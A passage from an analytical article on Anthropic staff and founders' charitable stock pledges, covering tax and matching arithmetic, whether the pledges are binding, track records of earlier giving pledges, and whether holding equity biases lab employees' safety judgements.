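She also gets a tax deduction for the gift, but probably can't use all of it. Federal law generally limits deductions for donated stock to 30% of the donor's income in any one year, and lets the donor carry the unused part forward for five years. If she sells her other $5 million of stock in the year of the gift and earns $500,000 a year, she can deduct about $2.4 million over the six years. If each dollar deducted saves her an average of 35 cents in tax, the deduction is worth about $0.8 million.

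The gift therefore costs her about $2.3 million. Charities receive between eight and nine dollars for every dollar she gives up.

Donating is a worse deal for employees with stock units. American law taxes these as wages when the shares arrive, whether the employee keeps or donates them. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic's units required both a period of service, usually four years, and the IPO's registration to take effect. The listing therefore left many employees who had already completed their service with a large tax bill. Donating the shares doesn't cancel that bill, so the deduction is the only tax benefit.

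If a later hire receives $10 million in stock units and gives a quarter of them, Anthropic matches her $2.5 million and charities receive $5 million. If the deduction saves her 45 cents on the dollar in federal and state tax, the gift costs her about $1.4 million, and charities receive about $3.60 for every dollar she gives up.

### Does pledging show that someone fears AI?

Pledging shows some generosity. The early joiner in the example gives up more than a third of her stock's after-tax value, and few people would do that for causes they didn't care about.

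But with the match, pledging is worthwhile for her if she values a dollar for her favourite charity more than about 12 cents for herself. For the later hire, the figure is about 28 cents. Plenty of people who would never call themselves altruists would take a deal like that, at least for part of their stock.

Gifts beyond the match are better evidence. Once the early joiner has reached the match limit and run out of usable deductions, giving away another dollar of stock costs her about 63 cents, and the charity gets only the dollar. One Anthropic employee who pledged half his equity has said he expects to donate most of the rest too. If many of his colleagues did the same, that would be far stronger evidence about them than their matched pledges are.

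The date of a pledge also matters. Shares worth $5 million at the IPO price were worth about $340,000 in March 2025. An employee who pledged them then was promising a lot of money, but she may not have expected to give away millions.

Employees choose their own causes, and Anthropic adds the same number of shares whether the money goes to AI safety research, malaria nets or the donor's old university. Charities with no connection to AI are also preparing for the money. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months working out how to expand quickly, according to KSL. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, has been in touch with a couple of Anthropic employees.

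A very worried employee might pledge less than a mildly worried colleague. The match covers gifts to 501(c)(3) charities, which cannot legally support political candidates and can do only limited lobbying. Someone who thinks legislation is the best protection against dangerous AI therefore has a reason to leave her stock unpledged and spend the proceeds on politics. The employee who pledged half his equity has said the pledge might have been a mistake, because political giving may do enough good to outweigh the match and the tax advantages.

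The founders get no match, so they would give up more than their staff for each dollar that reaches a charity. But they would each have about $4 billion left, and giving away the other $16 billion would hardly affect how they live. In his January essay, Amodei based the pledge mainly on the responsibility of people who get rich from AI to deal with its economic consequences, rather than on the risk of extinction. He warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". Someone could hold that view and think the risk of an AI catastrophe is negligible, though Amodei plainly doesn't think it is.

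The pledge also helps Anthropic by making it more attractive to idealistic recruits and giving it an answer to critics of its founders' wealth. Even fairly selfish founders might therefore have made the same promise, particularly if they could withdraw it later, though that doesn't make Anthropic's founders insincere.

### Can they back out?

According to Canelakes, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges in its S-1 as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent with no legal force. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. Sataua adds that they could use private foundations or other philanthropic vehicles as well as ordinary charities. A founder could therefore keep the promise by moving stock into a foundation they run, years before any of it reaches a working charity.

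This wording is weak evidence of what the founders intend. A company's lawyers would want it in a prospectus even if all seven were certain to give, because it protects the company if one of them dies, divorces or changes their mind. The founders have also repeated the promise in public, so breaking it would be embarrassing.

Accounts differ on whether the staff pledges are binding. The employee who pledged half his equity calls his promise legally binding. Other reports treat these pledges as statements of intent, and UA.News says the final sum depends on whether employees fulfil their commitments. Both could be right, since people sometimes break binding promises, and different groups of employees may have signed different terms.

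The S-1 is clearer about when Anthropic has to pay. The matching terms refer to donated shares, so the company owes the match when an employee donates shares, not when she pledges them. Its accounts fit this reading, with a $2 billion expense recorded for the shares staff donated in August. If Anthropic owed the match on pledges, matching all of them would have cost nearly $40 billion at the same share price, more than twice its revenue for the first half of 2026.

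But this doesn't show whether an employee who has pledged must go on to donate. The published extracts from the plan contain no clause on withdrawal. The employee's description is first-hand and specific, so he is probably right about his own agreement, but the $20 billion may not all be on the same terms.

Even a binding pledge might be hard to enforce. American courts sometimes enforce promises to give to charity, especially when someone else has relied on them, and Anthropic could argue that it set aside matching shares because of the pledges. But the company would look strange suing its own employees for giving too little, and it would save the cost of the match by not enforcing the pledges. A charity would struggle to sue if the pledge didn't name it as the recipient.

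Whether the pledges are binding also affects what we can learn from the gifts. If they are, charities can be more confident of receiving the money, but an employee who hands over her shares in 2027 may only be doing what she agreed to years earlier. If she is free to withdraw and still gives away stock worth about fifteen times what it was in March 2025, that is much better evidence of her generosity. In both cases she can still change her mind about the cause. An employee who pledged half her equity in 2022 with AI safety in mind would still keep her promise if she gave that half to a children's hospital.

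## How often are such pledges kept?

We can't yet tell how many of Anthropic's pledgers will keep their word, because the lock-up still covers most of their stock. Three older pledges give a rough idea of what to expect. Billionaires who sign the Giving Pledge promise to donate at least half their wealth, Founders Pledge members promise part of what they make if they sell their companies, and Giving What We Can pledgers promise 10% of their income.

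The first two rows of the table come from Collins, DeVaan and colleagues' *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the third from Founders Pledge's *Maximize Your Impact This Giving Season*, and the last from Whitfield's *Giving What We Can’s 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (2025).

| Promise | Who | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving Pledge, signers who have died | 22 American individuals or couples | 2010 to 2025 | 8 gave at least half; the average was 43% |
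| Giving Pledge, living signers from 2010 | 32 American individuals or couples who are still billionaires | 2010 to 2025 | 1 couple has given at least half; together they have given 17.8% |
| Founders Pledge | About 2,050 entrepreneurs | 2015 to April 2025 | Over $11.5 billion pledged and over $1.5 billion donated |
| 10% income pledge | People who pledged from 2013 to 2023 | Up to ten years after pledging | 59% recorded a gift in the first year, about 30% after five years |

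### Billionaires

Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge in 2010. It is the closest precedent for the promise made by Anthropic's founders, since it is also public, is not legally binding and has no deadline. Signers can keep it through their wills, so those still alive have time to fulfill it.

Eight of those 22 kept the promise. Collins and colleagues at the Institute for Policy Studies, a progressive think tank, count 13 who fell short and do not account for the other one. Some of the estates were still being settled. They put the combined wealth of all 22 at death at $43.4 billion, but that of 14 of the same people at $59 billion. These totals can't both be right unless they measure different things.

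The result for living signers looks worse than it is. Collins and colleagues divide a signer's total gifts by the sum of those gifts and the signer's present wealth. Suppose a signer had $10 billion in 2010 and gave away half at once. If the other $5 billion grew by 283%, as the wealth of these 32 signers did, she would now have about $19 billion. The formula would put her giving at only 21%. She hardly broke her word, though one could argue that she now owes half of the growth as well.

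A pledge is harder to fulfill when the donor's wealth grows quickly. MacKenzie Scott has given away $26 billion, according to Fortune (2026), but her net worth keeps rising because of her Amazon shares. Chuck Collins told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Is the Giving Pledge Living Up to Its Potential?* (2025), that Giving Pledge signers were not to blame for their wealth growing faster than their giving.

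In *Bill and Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett’s Giving Pledge*, Lutz (2025) reports the Giving Pledge organisation's reply that the study used incomplete data and left out gifts to foundations. The complaint about foundations is wrong, because $164 billion of the $206 billion that the study counts went to private foundations. The data are incomplete, though, as Collins and colleagues acknowledge. They cannot see most gifts made anonymously, through DAFs or through private companies, so the true rates are probably somewhat higher. The claim in Lutz's headline that only nine of 256 signers have followed through is misleading, because the study never assessed most of the living signers.

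Growth is less of a problem for Anthropic's founders, because they promised 80% of their stock. Once they hand that over, they will have kept the promise, whatever happens to the price afterwards. But most of them are under 50, so they could delay giving for decades without technically breaking the promise.

### Company founders

Like lab staff who pledge, Founders Pledge members promise part of their stake in a private company before anyone knows what it will be worth. The organisation doesn't publish a fulfilment rate. The $1.5 billion donated is 13% of the $11.5 billion pledged, but the rest isn't necessarily overdue, because many members haven't sold their companies and some never will.

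Founders Pledge's published donation totals also vary. *Funding high-impact global change* puts all donations up to March 2026 at $1.7 billion, including almost $298 million in 2025, while *5 Moments of Progress We’re Proud Of* puts the total at more than $2 billion.

Anthropic's staff would be best compared with members who have already sold their companies, because the listing gave the staff's shares a market and so put them in much the same position. A good study would take everyone who sold a company in, say, 2020 and compare what they had promised with what they had given five years later.

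### The 10% pledge

Giving What We Can, whose pledgers include some Anthropic staff, has much better data. Whitfield, who works there, fitted a curve to the share of pledgers who record any donation *t* years after signing:

share recording = 27.8% + 31.6% × 0.52^*t*

This gives 59% in the first year, 44% a year later, 36% the year after that and 29% after five years. Most people who stop do so early. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* found that people drop out faster than this, but those who stay give more over time.

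Pledgers don't have to record their gifts, so some who recorded none may still be giving. To check, Whitfield surveyed people who had recorded nothing in 2023. Only a tenth replied, and slightly over half of those said they had donated. He then followed up with some who had not replied, and nobody who gave a usable answer had donated to a highly effective charity that year. If they were typical of those who hadn't replied, only about 5% of the people who recorded nothing were giving, and about 40% of all pledgers gave to highly effective charities in 2023, a figure that excludes gifts to places like a local hospital. Several respondents had too little income that year or planned to give later, which is compatible with a lifetime pledge.

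Charities care more about how much money they receive than about how many people keep their pledges, and the amount can rise even as the number falls. Of the 94 people in Giving What We Can's data who pledged in 2011, 63% recorded a gift in their first year, and the average across the whole group was about $4,500. Twelve years later only 30% recorded a gift, but the average had risen to almost $12,800, after inflation, because those still giving gave far more. Whitfield excluded this small group of early enthusiasts when estimating how much newer pledgers give, but Anthropic's pledges also depend heavily on early joiners.

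An income pledge is harder to keep than a stock pledge. The donor has to give up part of her salary every year for about 35 years, often starting in her twenties, whereas an Anthropic employee can keep her promise with a single transfer. The employee also has a donation match, tax advantages and colleagues doing the same. The 59% of income pledgers who record something in their first year may therefore be a better guide to how many Anthropic staff will keep their pledges than the 30% who do so after five years, and the share at Anthropic will probably be higher than 59%. But Anthropic's staff are also giving up far more money at once than most people who tithe.

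### If the share price falls

A lower share price could leave charities with much less than they expect, even if every Anthropic employee kept their pledge. At $25.91 a share, the price in the spring tender offer, the roughly 242 million shares that staff have pledged would be worth $6.3 billion instead of $20 billion. The company's match would shrink in proportion. Some employees would also find it harder to give, because someone who had planned to buy a house with the half she kept might need more than half.

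The collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, was a different kind of failure. He had pledged to give away his fortune, but he lost it all when FTX failed in 2022, as Dina (2026) notes in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*. His Future Fund had promised grants to many EA charities. Some never got the money, and others had to return what they had received, because FTX was a fraud and its creditors had a claim on what it had given away.

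A fall in a listed company's share price doesn't give anyone such a claim. Jeff Kaufman, who works at the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, told Transformer that donations of legitimately earned Anthropic stock would be safe from clawback even if the whole AI industry collapsed. That should hold as long as the donor was solvent and the company was honest when she made the gift. A charity that had already received cash would keep it, but one waiting for a grant from a DAF that held mostly Anthropic shares would get less.

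### If the donor changes

People in effective altruism use "value drift" to mean a gradual change in what someone cares about. The philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the movement, told Transformer that some of its leading figures had already changed in this way. There is no good estimate of how common value drift is. Giving What We Can's drop-out figures combine people whose values drifted with people who were unemployed, forgot, or stopped filling in the form.

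An engineer at a lab who pledged half her stock at 26, when it was worth little and she had no children, may no longer want to keep the pledge at 33, when she has two children and $10 million. She might also lose faith in the charities she had in mind, or come to think AI is less dangerous than she once believed.

Social pressure helps people keep public promises, but it can weaken. Fortune (2026) reports that the technology investor Peter Thiel has been telling Giving Pledge signers to abandon their commitments. He says the campaign has run out of energy. If rich people in Silicon Valley came to find such pledges embarrassing, Anthropic's donors would have one less reason to keep theirs.

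Donors can also keep a pledge but change the recipient, as Warren Buffett did. He had given Berkshire Hathaway stock to the Gates Foundation every year since 2006. In 2024 he announced that the gifts would stop at his death and that a charitable trust run by his children would distribute the rest of his estate.

### If the money waits

Delay is probably the most likely problem, because a donor can put off giving for years while still intending to do it. The harm depends on the cause. A malaria charity can still use a gift that arrives ten years late, although people will have died in the meantime. But a donor who thinks the next five years will determine whether AI goes well should expect a grant to a safety group in 2036 to be nearly useless.

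Much of the waiting may happen inside donor-advised funds (DAFs). Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff, who runs public goods work at the payments company Stripe, estimated that Anthropic employees could have up to $60 billion in DAFs afterwards, according to Spear's. All American DAFs together held about $326 billion in 2024.

A fund's payout rate is the grants it makes in a year divided by its assets. Industry figures generally put the rate for American DAFs as a whole at over 20%. At exactly 20%, with no investment growth, about half of a donation would have left the account after three years. The DAF rate is well above the roughly 5% a year that private foundations must generally pay out. According to Collins and colleagues, the median payout rate in 2023 was 9.2% for the foundations of living 2010 Giving Pledge signers and 6.5% for those of signers who had died.

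But the average payout rate is weak evidence about any one donor. Suppose one account holds $80 million and pays out nothing, while 20 others hold $1 million each and pay out everything. Together they have a payout rate of 20%, though no single account is near that rate. The totals can also count a transfer from one donor-advised fund to another as a grant. Some of Anthropic's early employees will have unusually large accounts, so the average for ordinary donors could be a poor guide to what they do.

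Donors who worry about delay can commit in advance to a spending deadline. Buffett required the Gates Foundation to spend each year's gift in full by the following year, on top of the legal minimum. A DAF holder could similarly set a date for emptying the account and share it with the charities she supports.

### Will AI donors be quicker?

Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". He expects people who get rich from AI to give with more urgency than earlier donors, and said this wealth comes with a sense of "extreme peril" as well as great promise.

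David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, expects the giving to start more slowly. He told Transformer that the very rich tend towards "modest giving or inaction" early on because they are busy and need time to work out what to do with so much money. But he thinks Anthropic's founders will follow through eventually, since they could hardly spend all their money or leave it all to their children.

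Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set a precedent for starting early when they launched their foundation in 2011, a year before Facebook went public. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that grew out of it, has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, KSL reports. Lab staff who want to give quickly can use Coefficient or a similar adviser instead of hiring their own researchers, which removes one of Callahan's reasons for delay.

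Believing that AI will soon transform the world can lead people to give sooner, but it can also lead them to wait for a higher share price. The match and the tax rules reward staff for putting shares into a DAF but not for granting the money to charities. Soskis and Callahan could therefore both be right if staff fill their accounts quickly in 2027 and empty them slowly.

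## Does stock still sway its owner once it has been pledged?

Until a pledged share becomes a grant, its value depends on how well the employer does, so the donor, or a cause she cares about, still gains or loses when the share price moves. Sceptics think this financial interest affects how lab staff judge AI risk and which charities they fund, but some staff think it hardly affects them.

### The case against trusting shareholders

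The sceptics don't have to assume that anyone is greedy or dishonest. Very few employees would help release a new model to protect their stock if a test showed beyond doubt that it would kill people, but safety evidence is rarely that clear. An evaluator might find a dozen worrying answers among thousands of harmless ones and have to decide whether to recommend a three-month delay. Competent people could disagree about this, so if her stock biased her slightly towards release, nobody could tell, including her. Her colleagues own the same stock, which biases them in the same direction, so their errors add up instead of cancelling out.

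Her stock could influence her giving in the same way. Suppose she is choosing between a charity that trains safety researchers and one that campaigns for a legal limit on training larger models. There are good reasons to prefer the training charity, such as a better track record or a clearer plan. Unlike the campaign, it also poses no threat to her employer's revenue. She could choose it without thinking about her stock, and an observer couldn't tell from her choice whether the stock had influenced it.

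When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, most employees demanded his return. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in non-profit law, said in the interview *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit* that of course they did, because they all had a financial interest in the for-profit company. That is plausible, but staff who liked Altman or thought the board had handled the matter badly would have demanded the same thing.

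Anthropic's leaders accept that safety and revenue can conflict, and most of the people who choose between them own the company's stock. Daniela Amodei told Fortune (2026) that the company might make choices that "feel in conflict with just the pure commercial interests of the business".

Some safety measures would not lower the share price. A licensing law might hurt smaller rivals more than Anthropic, and a reputation for caution helps sell software to banks and hospitals. The sceptics' argument is strongest for measures that would plainly cost the company money, such as a long pause in training.

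### What would a fall in the share price cost?

The early joiner from the earlier example, who pledges half of her $10 million of stock, keeps $5 million, and her causes are due to receive $20 million, all in Anthropic shares. Suppose Congress is considering a safety rule that would cut the share price by 10%. The rule would cost her $0.5 million and her causes $2 million. If she had pledged nothing, it would have cost her $1 million and wouldn't have cost charity anything.

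The pledge has halved her private stake and created a charitable stake four times as large as the private stake she has left. Before tax, she has more to lose overall than she did before the pledge if she values a dollar for her causes at more than 25 cents of her own money.

After tax, the threshold falls to about 12 cents, the same point at which the pledge became worth making. The two thresholds match because everything in the deal, including her tax bill, moves roughly in line with the share price. If pledging is better for her than keeping the stock when shares are at $83, she also loses more from a drop to $75 than she would have if she had kept it. So the donors who find the match attractive, presumably most of those who pledge, have a larger total interest in Anthropic's success after pledging than before.

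The figures differ for other donors:

| Donor | Stock kept | Stock due to charity | Cost to the donor of a 10% fall | Cost to charity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early joiner with $10 million, pledging half | $5 million | $20 million | $0.5 million | $2 million |
| Later hire with $10 million, pledging a quarter | $7.5 million | $5 million | $0.75 million | $0.5 million |
| OpenAI employee with $10 million, pledging half, no match | $5 million | $5 million | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
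| Anthropic founder with $20 billion, pledging 80% | $4 billion | $16 billion | $400 million | $1.6 billion |

Without a match, the founders' pledge shifts their stake from themselves to charity but doesn't enlarge it. Each could lose $400 million of the $4 billion they would keep and hardly notice, so personal wealth probably isn't their main influence. They have spent more than five years building the company and have said publicly that it makes AI safer. The wish to be proved right could influence them even if they gave away every share.

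Each extra dollar of private stock also matters less to an ordinary employee as her stake grows. The first $2 million might buy a house, but going from $30 million to $40 million buys little that she needs. Extra donations keep more of their value, because the millionth malaria net does almost as much good as the first. If a rich employee takes giving seriously, her charitable stake could easily come to influence her more than her private one.

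The pull of pledged stock may also be harder to resist. Few people could comfortably oppose a safety law to protect their own fortune, but someone could feel good about opposing it to protect money for sick children. The sums grow if she counts other people's pledges as well as her own. Anthropic, its founders and its staff have set aside or pledged stock worth $248 billion for public causes, so a 10% fall in its value would take away nearly $25 billion. Someone who reasons like this can find a charitable argument against almost any rule that would cost Anthropic money.

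How much this matters depends on the cause. If her $20 million is for malaria nets, the rule takes away $2 million worth of nets and does nothing for malaria in return. If it is for AI safety, she has to weigh the $2 million against what the rule does for safety. A donor who would spend $2 million to get the rule passed should support it, even though it costs her charities that much. A safety-motivated donor's cause therefore gives her a reason to accept the loss, which other donors' causes don't. This offsets the stock's influence only if she judges the rule fairly, and the sceptics' main worry is that she won't.

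### Experiments on self-serving judgement

No one has published a study of how equity affects the judgement of lab staff. The closest evidence comes from experiments on other people, usually with small sums at stake.

Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, review experiments in which they and their colleagues randomly assigned people to play the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. The plaintiff sought $100,000 for injuries. Both sides read the same case materials and guessed how much a judge had awarded after reading them. On average, the plaintiffs' guesses were almost twice the defendants'. The researchers attributed the gap to each side giving more weight to the facts that helped it.

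Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, used the same case to test a remedy on 98 MBA students. Pairs of students had 30 minutes to agree a settlement, and each side lost $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes they took. The outcome counted towards their course grade, and they earned a reward for guessing the judge's award accurately. Half the pairs had to list the weaknesses in their own case before bargaining.

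| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Average gap between the plaintiff's guess and the defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |

Just warning people about the bias had no effect in the researchers' earlier work. Participants who learned about it expected to see it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Experience doesn't reliably remove the bias either, and Babcock and colleagues cite evidence of it in veteran trial lawyers and in people who negotiate teachers' contracts.

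A lab employee would probably show this bias too. If a few points towards a grade can change how MBA students read 27 pages of evidence, a $40 million stake could change how an engineer reads a safety report. But the experiments gave each participant both a side and a reward for winning, so they can't show how much of the bias came from the reward. Having a side may be enough. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched the same rough football game between their universities, and each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group did, even though none of the students had money at stake. An Anthropic employee who owns no shares would still have a side, and so might show the same bias.

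Don Moore, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman studied a situation closer to that of a lab's safety evaluator. They asked people to act as auditors and value a fictional company for either its buyer or its seller. The auditors' private valuations leaned towards their client's interests, even though they had a reason to be accurate. An evaluator who owns stock in the company whose model she is testing has a similar conflict of interest. But she has more time than the participants did, colleagues who check her work, and a reputation to protect, which should all help her judge accurately. She also has a personal reason not to miss a real danger, because it may harm her too.

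The usual response to such a conflict is to disclose it. Holden Karnofsky, for example, has disclosed a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his marriage to Daniela Amodei. But Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found disclosure can make advice worse. In their experiment, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Some advisers earned more if the guess was too high. These advisers exaggerated more when the guesser knew about the conflict than when it stayed secret, perhaps because exaggerating felt more acceptable once the guesser had been warned. The guessers discounted the advice, but not by enough to offset the exaggeration.

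Those advisers were strangers to the guessers and had no reputation to lose with them. Someone like Karnofsky has to deal with the same people for decades, and many of his readers already discount what he says, so disclosure probably doesn't make him exaggerate. The guessers' mistake is more relevant, because a charity that asks an Anthropic employee how to spend her grant may know exactly how many shares she owns but have no idea how far to discount her advice.

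### Can owning stock change someone's politics?

One large experiment did randomise ownership. For *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters about six weeks before the 2015 election. They gave 1,036 voters stocks, or vouchers to buy stocks, worth about $50 or $100, and the other 309 nothing. Most of the assets tracked Israeli or Palestinian banks, telecoms companies or market indices. Each week participants could trade up to a tenth of their holding, and they lost that tenth if they made no decision, so they had a reason to pay attention.

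The researchers asked about politics in separate surveys that seemed unrelated to the stocks. This worked well, since only one participant mentioned the election when asked what the study might reveal.

Owning stocks changed how people voted. Of those who received stocks, 30.9% voted for parties that wanted to restart the peace process, compared with 24.8% of those who didn't. They were also less likely to vote for parties sceptical of peace talks (31.2% compared with 35.8%), though the evidence for this difference is somewhat weaker. The difference between the groups remained a year later, when the researchers asked 943 of the participants how they would vote.

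Owning stock seems to have changed what Jha and Shayo's participants paid attention to, and this changed their opinions. The new shareholders started reading more financial news and came to think that a peace agreement would be better for Israel's economy, but not that it would be better for them personally. Financial self-interest doesn't seem to explain their votes, even though peace talks tend to raise share prices in Israel. Jha and Shayo had cashed out about a third of the stock group just before the election, and those people changed their votes at least as much as the rest. Holdings worth $50 also had almost as much effect as holdings worth $100.

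If the same thing happens at AI labs, an engineer who has spent four years following Anthropic's revenue may have come to see AI mainly as a growing business, and selling her stock won't undo that. Her new view isn't necessarily mistaken, since she may have learned something true about how useful AI is.

Most of those voters hadn't been thinking about the stock market, so even a tiny holding gave them something new to think about. Lab employees already think about their company all day, with or without stock, so the effect through attention may come mostly from the job, and the stock may add little.

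The amount of money is also different. The average stake at Anthropic is more than $40 million, at least 400,000 times the larger of the two holdings in the experiment. In the experiment $50 worked almost as well as $100, but that is very little evidence about sums as large as $40 million, and Jha and Shayo say their results don't rule out a direct effect from larger stakes. The experiment is good evidence that stock can change its owner's political views without any conscious self-interest, but it doesn't show how much a $40 million stake would change them.

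### The argument under Carlsmith's post

The most detailed public discussion among people directly affected took place in the comments on Joe Carlsmith's post about leaving Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. His new job was to help design Claude's character and the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He wrote that technology like Anthropic's had at least a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave the company or see its stock lose value, but said some risk of distorted incentives would remain.

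A commenter named Adam asked why Carlsmith was taking equity at all. Adam argued that someone whose job might lead him to conclude that a model was unsafe should first make sure he wouldn't lose a fortune by saying so. Carlsmith already owned shares in other companies that would benefit from AI. Adam thought it would be better to sell those too, but considered them a smaller problem because lab staff have much more influence over their own company's value than over other companies'.

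Drake Thomas, who works on Anthropic's pretraining team and is the employee mentioned earlier who pledged half his equity, replied on his own behalf. He said that his stock didn't affect his decisions much and that the good he could do with the money was worth the risk. His reasons were:

- Pledging half his stock had been an easy decision, and he didn't remember his own wealth having much to do with it. He expected the effects of his decisions on Anthropic as a whole to matter far more, relative to his own wealth, than the pledge did.
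- The pledged money could still bias him, but his own shares added almost nothing to that bias. His colleagues had pledged far more stock to causes like his, so he would have had 99% of the same charitable reason to want Anthropic to succeed even if he owned nothing.
- When he argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, he didn't notice his equity affecting him, and he wasn't sure he had ever thought about it at those moments.
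- If money really drove his behaviour, he would put much more effort into reducing his taxes.
- His social and professional surroundings distorted his views far more than stock did. Even the choice to live in Berkeley or San Francisco, he thought, affected people's outlook on these questions at least ten times as much.

He added that other people might react differently. He had considered irrevocably committing all of his equity to charity, or finding a way never to own it. He thought this might be useful mainly as a signal, because in a crisis it could help to have one employee whom nobody could accuse of protecting his shares.

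Another commenter objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not having thought about the money was poor evidence that it had no effect. Thomas agreed that this was a real risk and said outsiders were entitled not to believe him. He thought he was biased by several things, including his friends, a secure and prestigious job, reluctance to hurt people's feelings and the pleasure of being in the know, but he remained confident that his equity was "a tiny tiny fraction" of the problem.

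The lawsuit experiments support this objection. Participants who knew about the bias still thought they were free of it, so we would expect a sincere report like his whether or not his stock affects him. His point about taxes is better evidence because it concerns what he does rather than what he notices. But plenty of people neglect their taxes and still feel differently about a company once they own part of it.

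The claim about his colleagues' stock is more plausible. Staff pledges and the match are worth about $66 billion together. If colleagues of the early joiner with $20 million due to charity gave about $2 billion to causes she supports, she would contribute only 1% of the total. That $2 billion is 3% of the $66 billion. Someone who cares about AI safety or global poverty can probably count on at least that much from colleagues, so 99% is a reasonable estimate of the colleagues' share.

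But this makes the charitable conflict look worse. If he's right, an employee who gave up all her stock would still have nearly as strong a charitable reason to want the share price to rise, and so would anyone outside the company who cares about the same causes. The argument also doesn't cover the half he hasn't pledged. He expects to donate most of that too, but it is his own money until he does.

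His claim about social surroundings is plausible, and the football study fits it. Another commenter accepted that it might be true but drew the opposite conclusion. If friends and colleagues bias people that strongly, lab staff should refuse the equity and also plan how to deal with the social pressure. This seems right, because a large bias is no reason to ignore a smaller one, especially if the smaller one is easier to remove.

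One commenter questioned whether anyone whose judgement depended on equity should have the job at all, since caring more about money than about human survival would mean something had already gone badly wrong. The reply was that no one is likely to face such an obvious choice, because we measure AI risk so badly that we will rarely know whether a particular decision affects human survival, and even honourable people rationalise when the facts are unclear.

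The commenters also disagreed about whether owning stock makes an employee more or less believable. One suggested that a warning is more credible when it goes against the speaker's financial interest. Another thought this worked only inside the company, where an employee can tell colleagues that a safety measure will cost her as much as it costs them. The public can't easily tell what is in a lab's interest, and many people already believe that talk of extinction is good for business. On this view, someone like Carlsmith, who may one day need outsiders to trust him, has more reason than most to refuse equity. Thomas agreed that the case for refusing was stronger for Carlsmith than for himself, at least as a signal.

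In his own reply, Carlsmith conceded more than Thomas had. He thought equity posed two real dangers, particularly for senior leaders, who have the most stock and the most influence. It could bias an employee's beliefs about what is safe, or it could leave those beliefs intact but give her a reason to do something that was good for shareholders and bad for the world. But the sum was too large for him to turn down casually. He hoped to give some of it away, and he also wanted security, freedom to choose his next job and money for his family. He would accept the equity for now and give it up later if he came to think he should.

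Anthropic could test whether pledged stock still sways its owner by anonymously surveying employees about costly safety measures. The survey could compare people who got their offers just before the May 2024 cut-off for the 3-to-1 match with people who got theirs just after. The two groups probably had similar views when they joined, but those with the 3-to-1 match have much more charitable money at stake. The groups would be small, so only a large difference would show up. This comparison would test only the effect of the charitable stake, but comparing people hired just before and just after a big jump in the company's valuation would test the effect of personal wealth.

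### Selling, refusing and giving it away

The simplest way to stop caring about a share price is to sell the shares. Our early joiner could sell the $5 million that she hasn't pledged and keep about $3.15 million after tax. She could also donate the pledged half and ask the donor-advised fund to sell it, along with the company's matching shares, as soon as the rules allow. Charity would still get about $20 million, and a later fall in the price wouldn't cost her or her causes anything. Diversifying like this removes far more of the conflict than pledging does, and she would still get the match.

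The lock-up prevents most staff from doing this before 2027, though they can decide now to do it as soon as it's allowed. It wouldn't remove the conflict completely, because an employee who stays will usually have unvested shares and may expect new grants. Moving the money into a broad American index fund would also still leave her with a lot of AI stock, though she would have much less influence over its value.

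Many staff also don't want to sell. Transformer reported before the listing that many of those who expect human-level AI soon seemed to think the market was undervaluing Anthropic. People who worry most about AI often expect it to become very powerful very quickly, so the employees with the best reason to end their conflict of interest may also be the most convinced that selling would be a mistake. Waiting will leave their charities with less money if they are wrong about the price, but if they are right, their financial interest in the company will keep growing.

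Refusing equity solves the problem more thoroughly but costs more. An early joiner who turned down $10 million of stock would also deprive charity of the $20 million it would have received had she pledged half. Anthropic's other shareholders would benefit instead. Carlsmith suspected that many people in effective altruism should be glad that Anthropic's staff hadn't all refused their stock, depending on how much the staff end up giving and to whom.

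A lab could limit the loss to charities by replacing stock with cash only for the people whose judgement matters most. Suppose 100 employees with a direct say over whether models are safe to release each gave up $10 million of stock. Charities would lose up to $2 billion, about 3% of what staff pledges and the match should bring them. That seems a reasonable price for having safety decisions made by people with no shares to protect, if the company paid them enough cash to make up for the lost stock. Carlsmith raised this possibility, but warned that if safety staff simply earned less than everyone else, some good researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to work on making models more capable instead. Employees paid in cash could also still worry about losing their jobs.

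People who keep their stock have simpler remedies, such as the exercise that worked on the MBA students. Before recommending a release, an evaluator could write down the best reasons to think the model is unsafe. A donor could write down the best reasons to fund a charity she is inclined to reject, particularly if it campaigns against her employer. No one knows whether the effect would last outside a classroom or hold for someone with several million dollars at stake, but the exercise takes only a few minutes to try.

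Few people are publicly known to have removed the conflict altogether. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic two months before any of his equity vested, told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's valuation. I know of no AI lab that pays its safety evaluators only in cash.

The largest known case involves investors rather than staff. Dustin Moskovitz, an early Anthropic investor, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their stake to a non-profit in 2025. Their spokesperson said they did this to avoid profiting personally, according to KSL. The transfer ended their private interest, which an 80% pledge would not have done. But if the non-profit still holds the shares and supports causes the couple care about, those causes still benefit when Anthropic's share price rises. The couple haven't named the non-profit, so outsiders can't check whether it has sold the shares.

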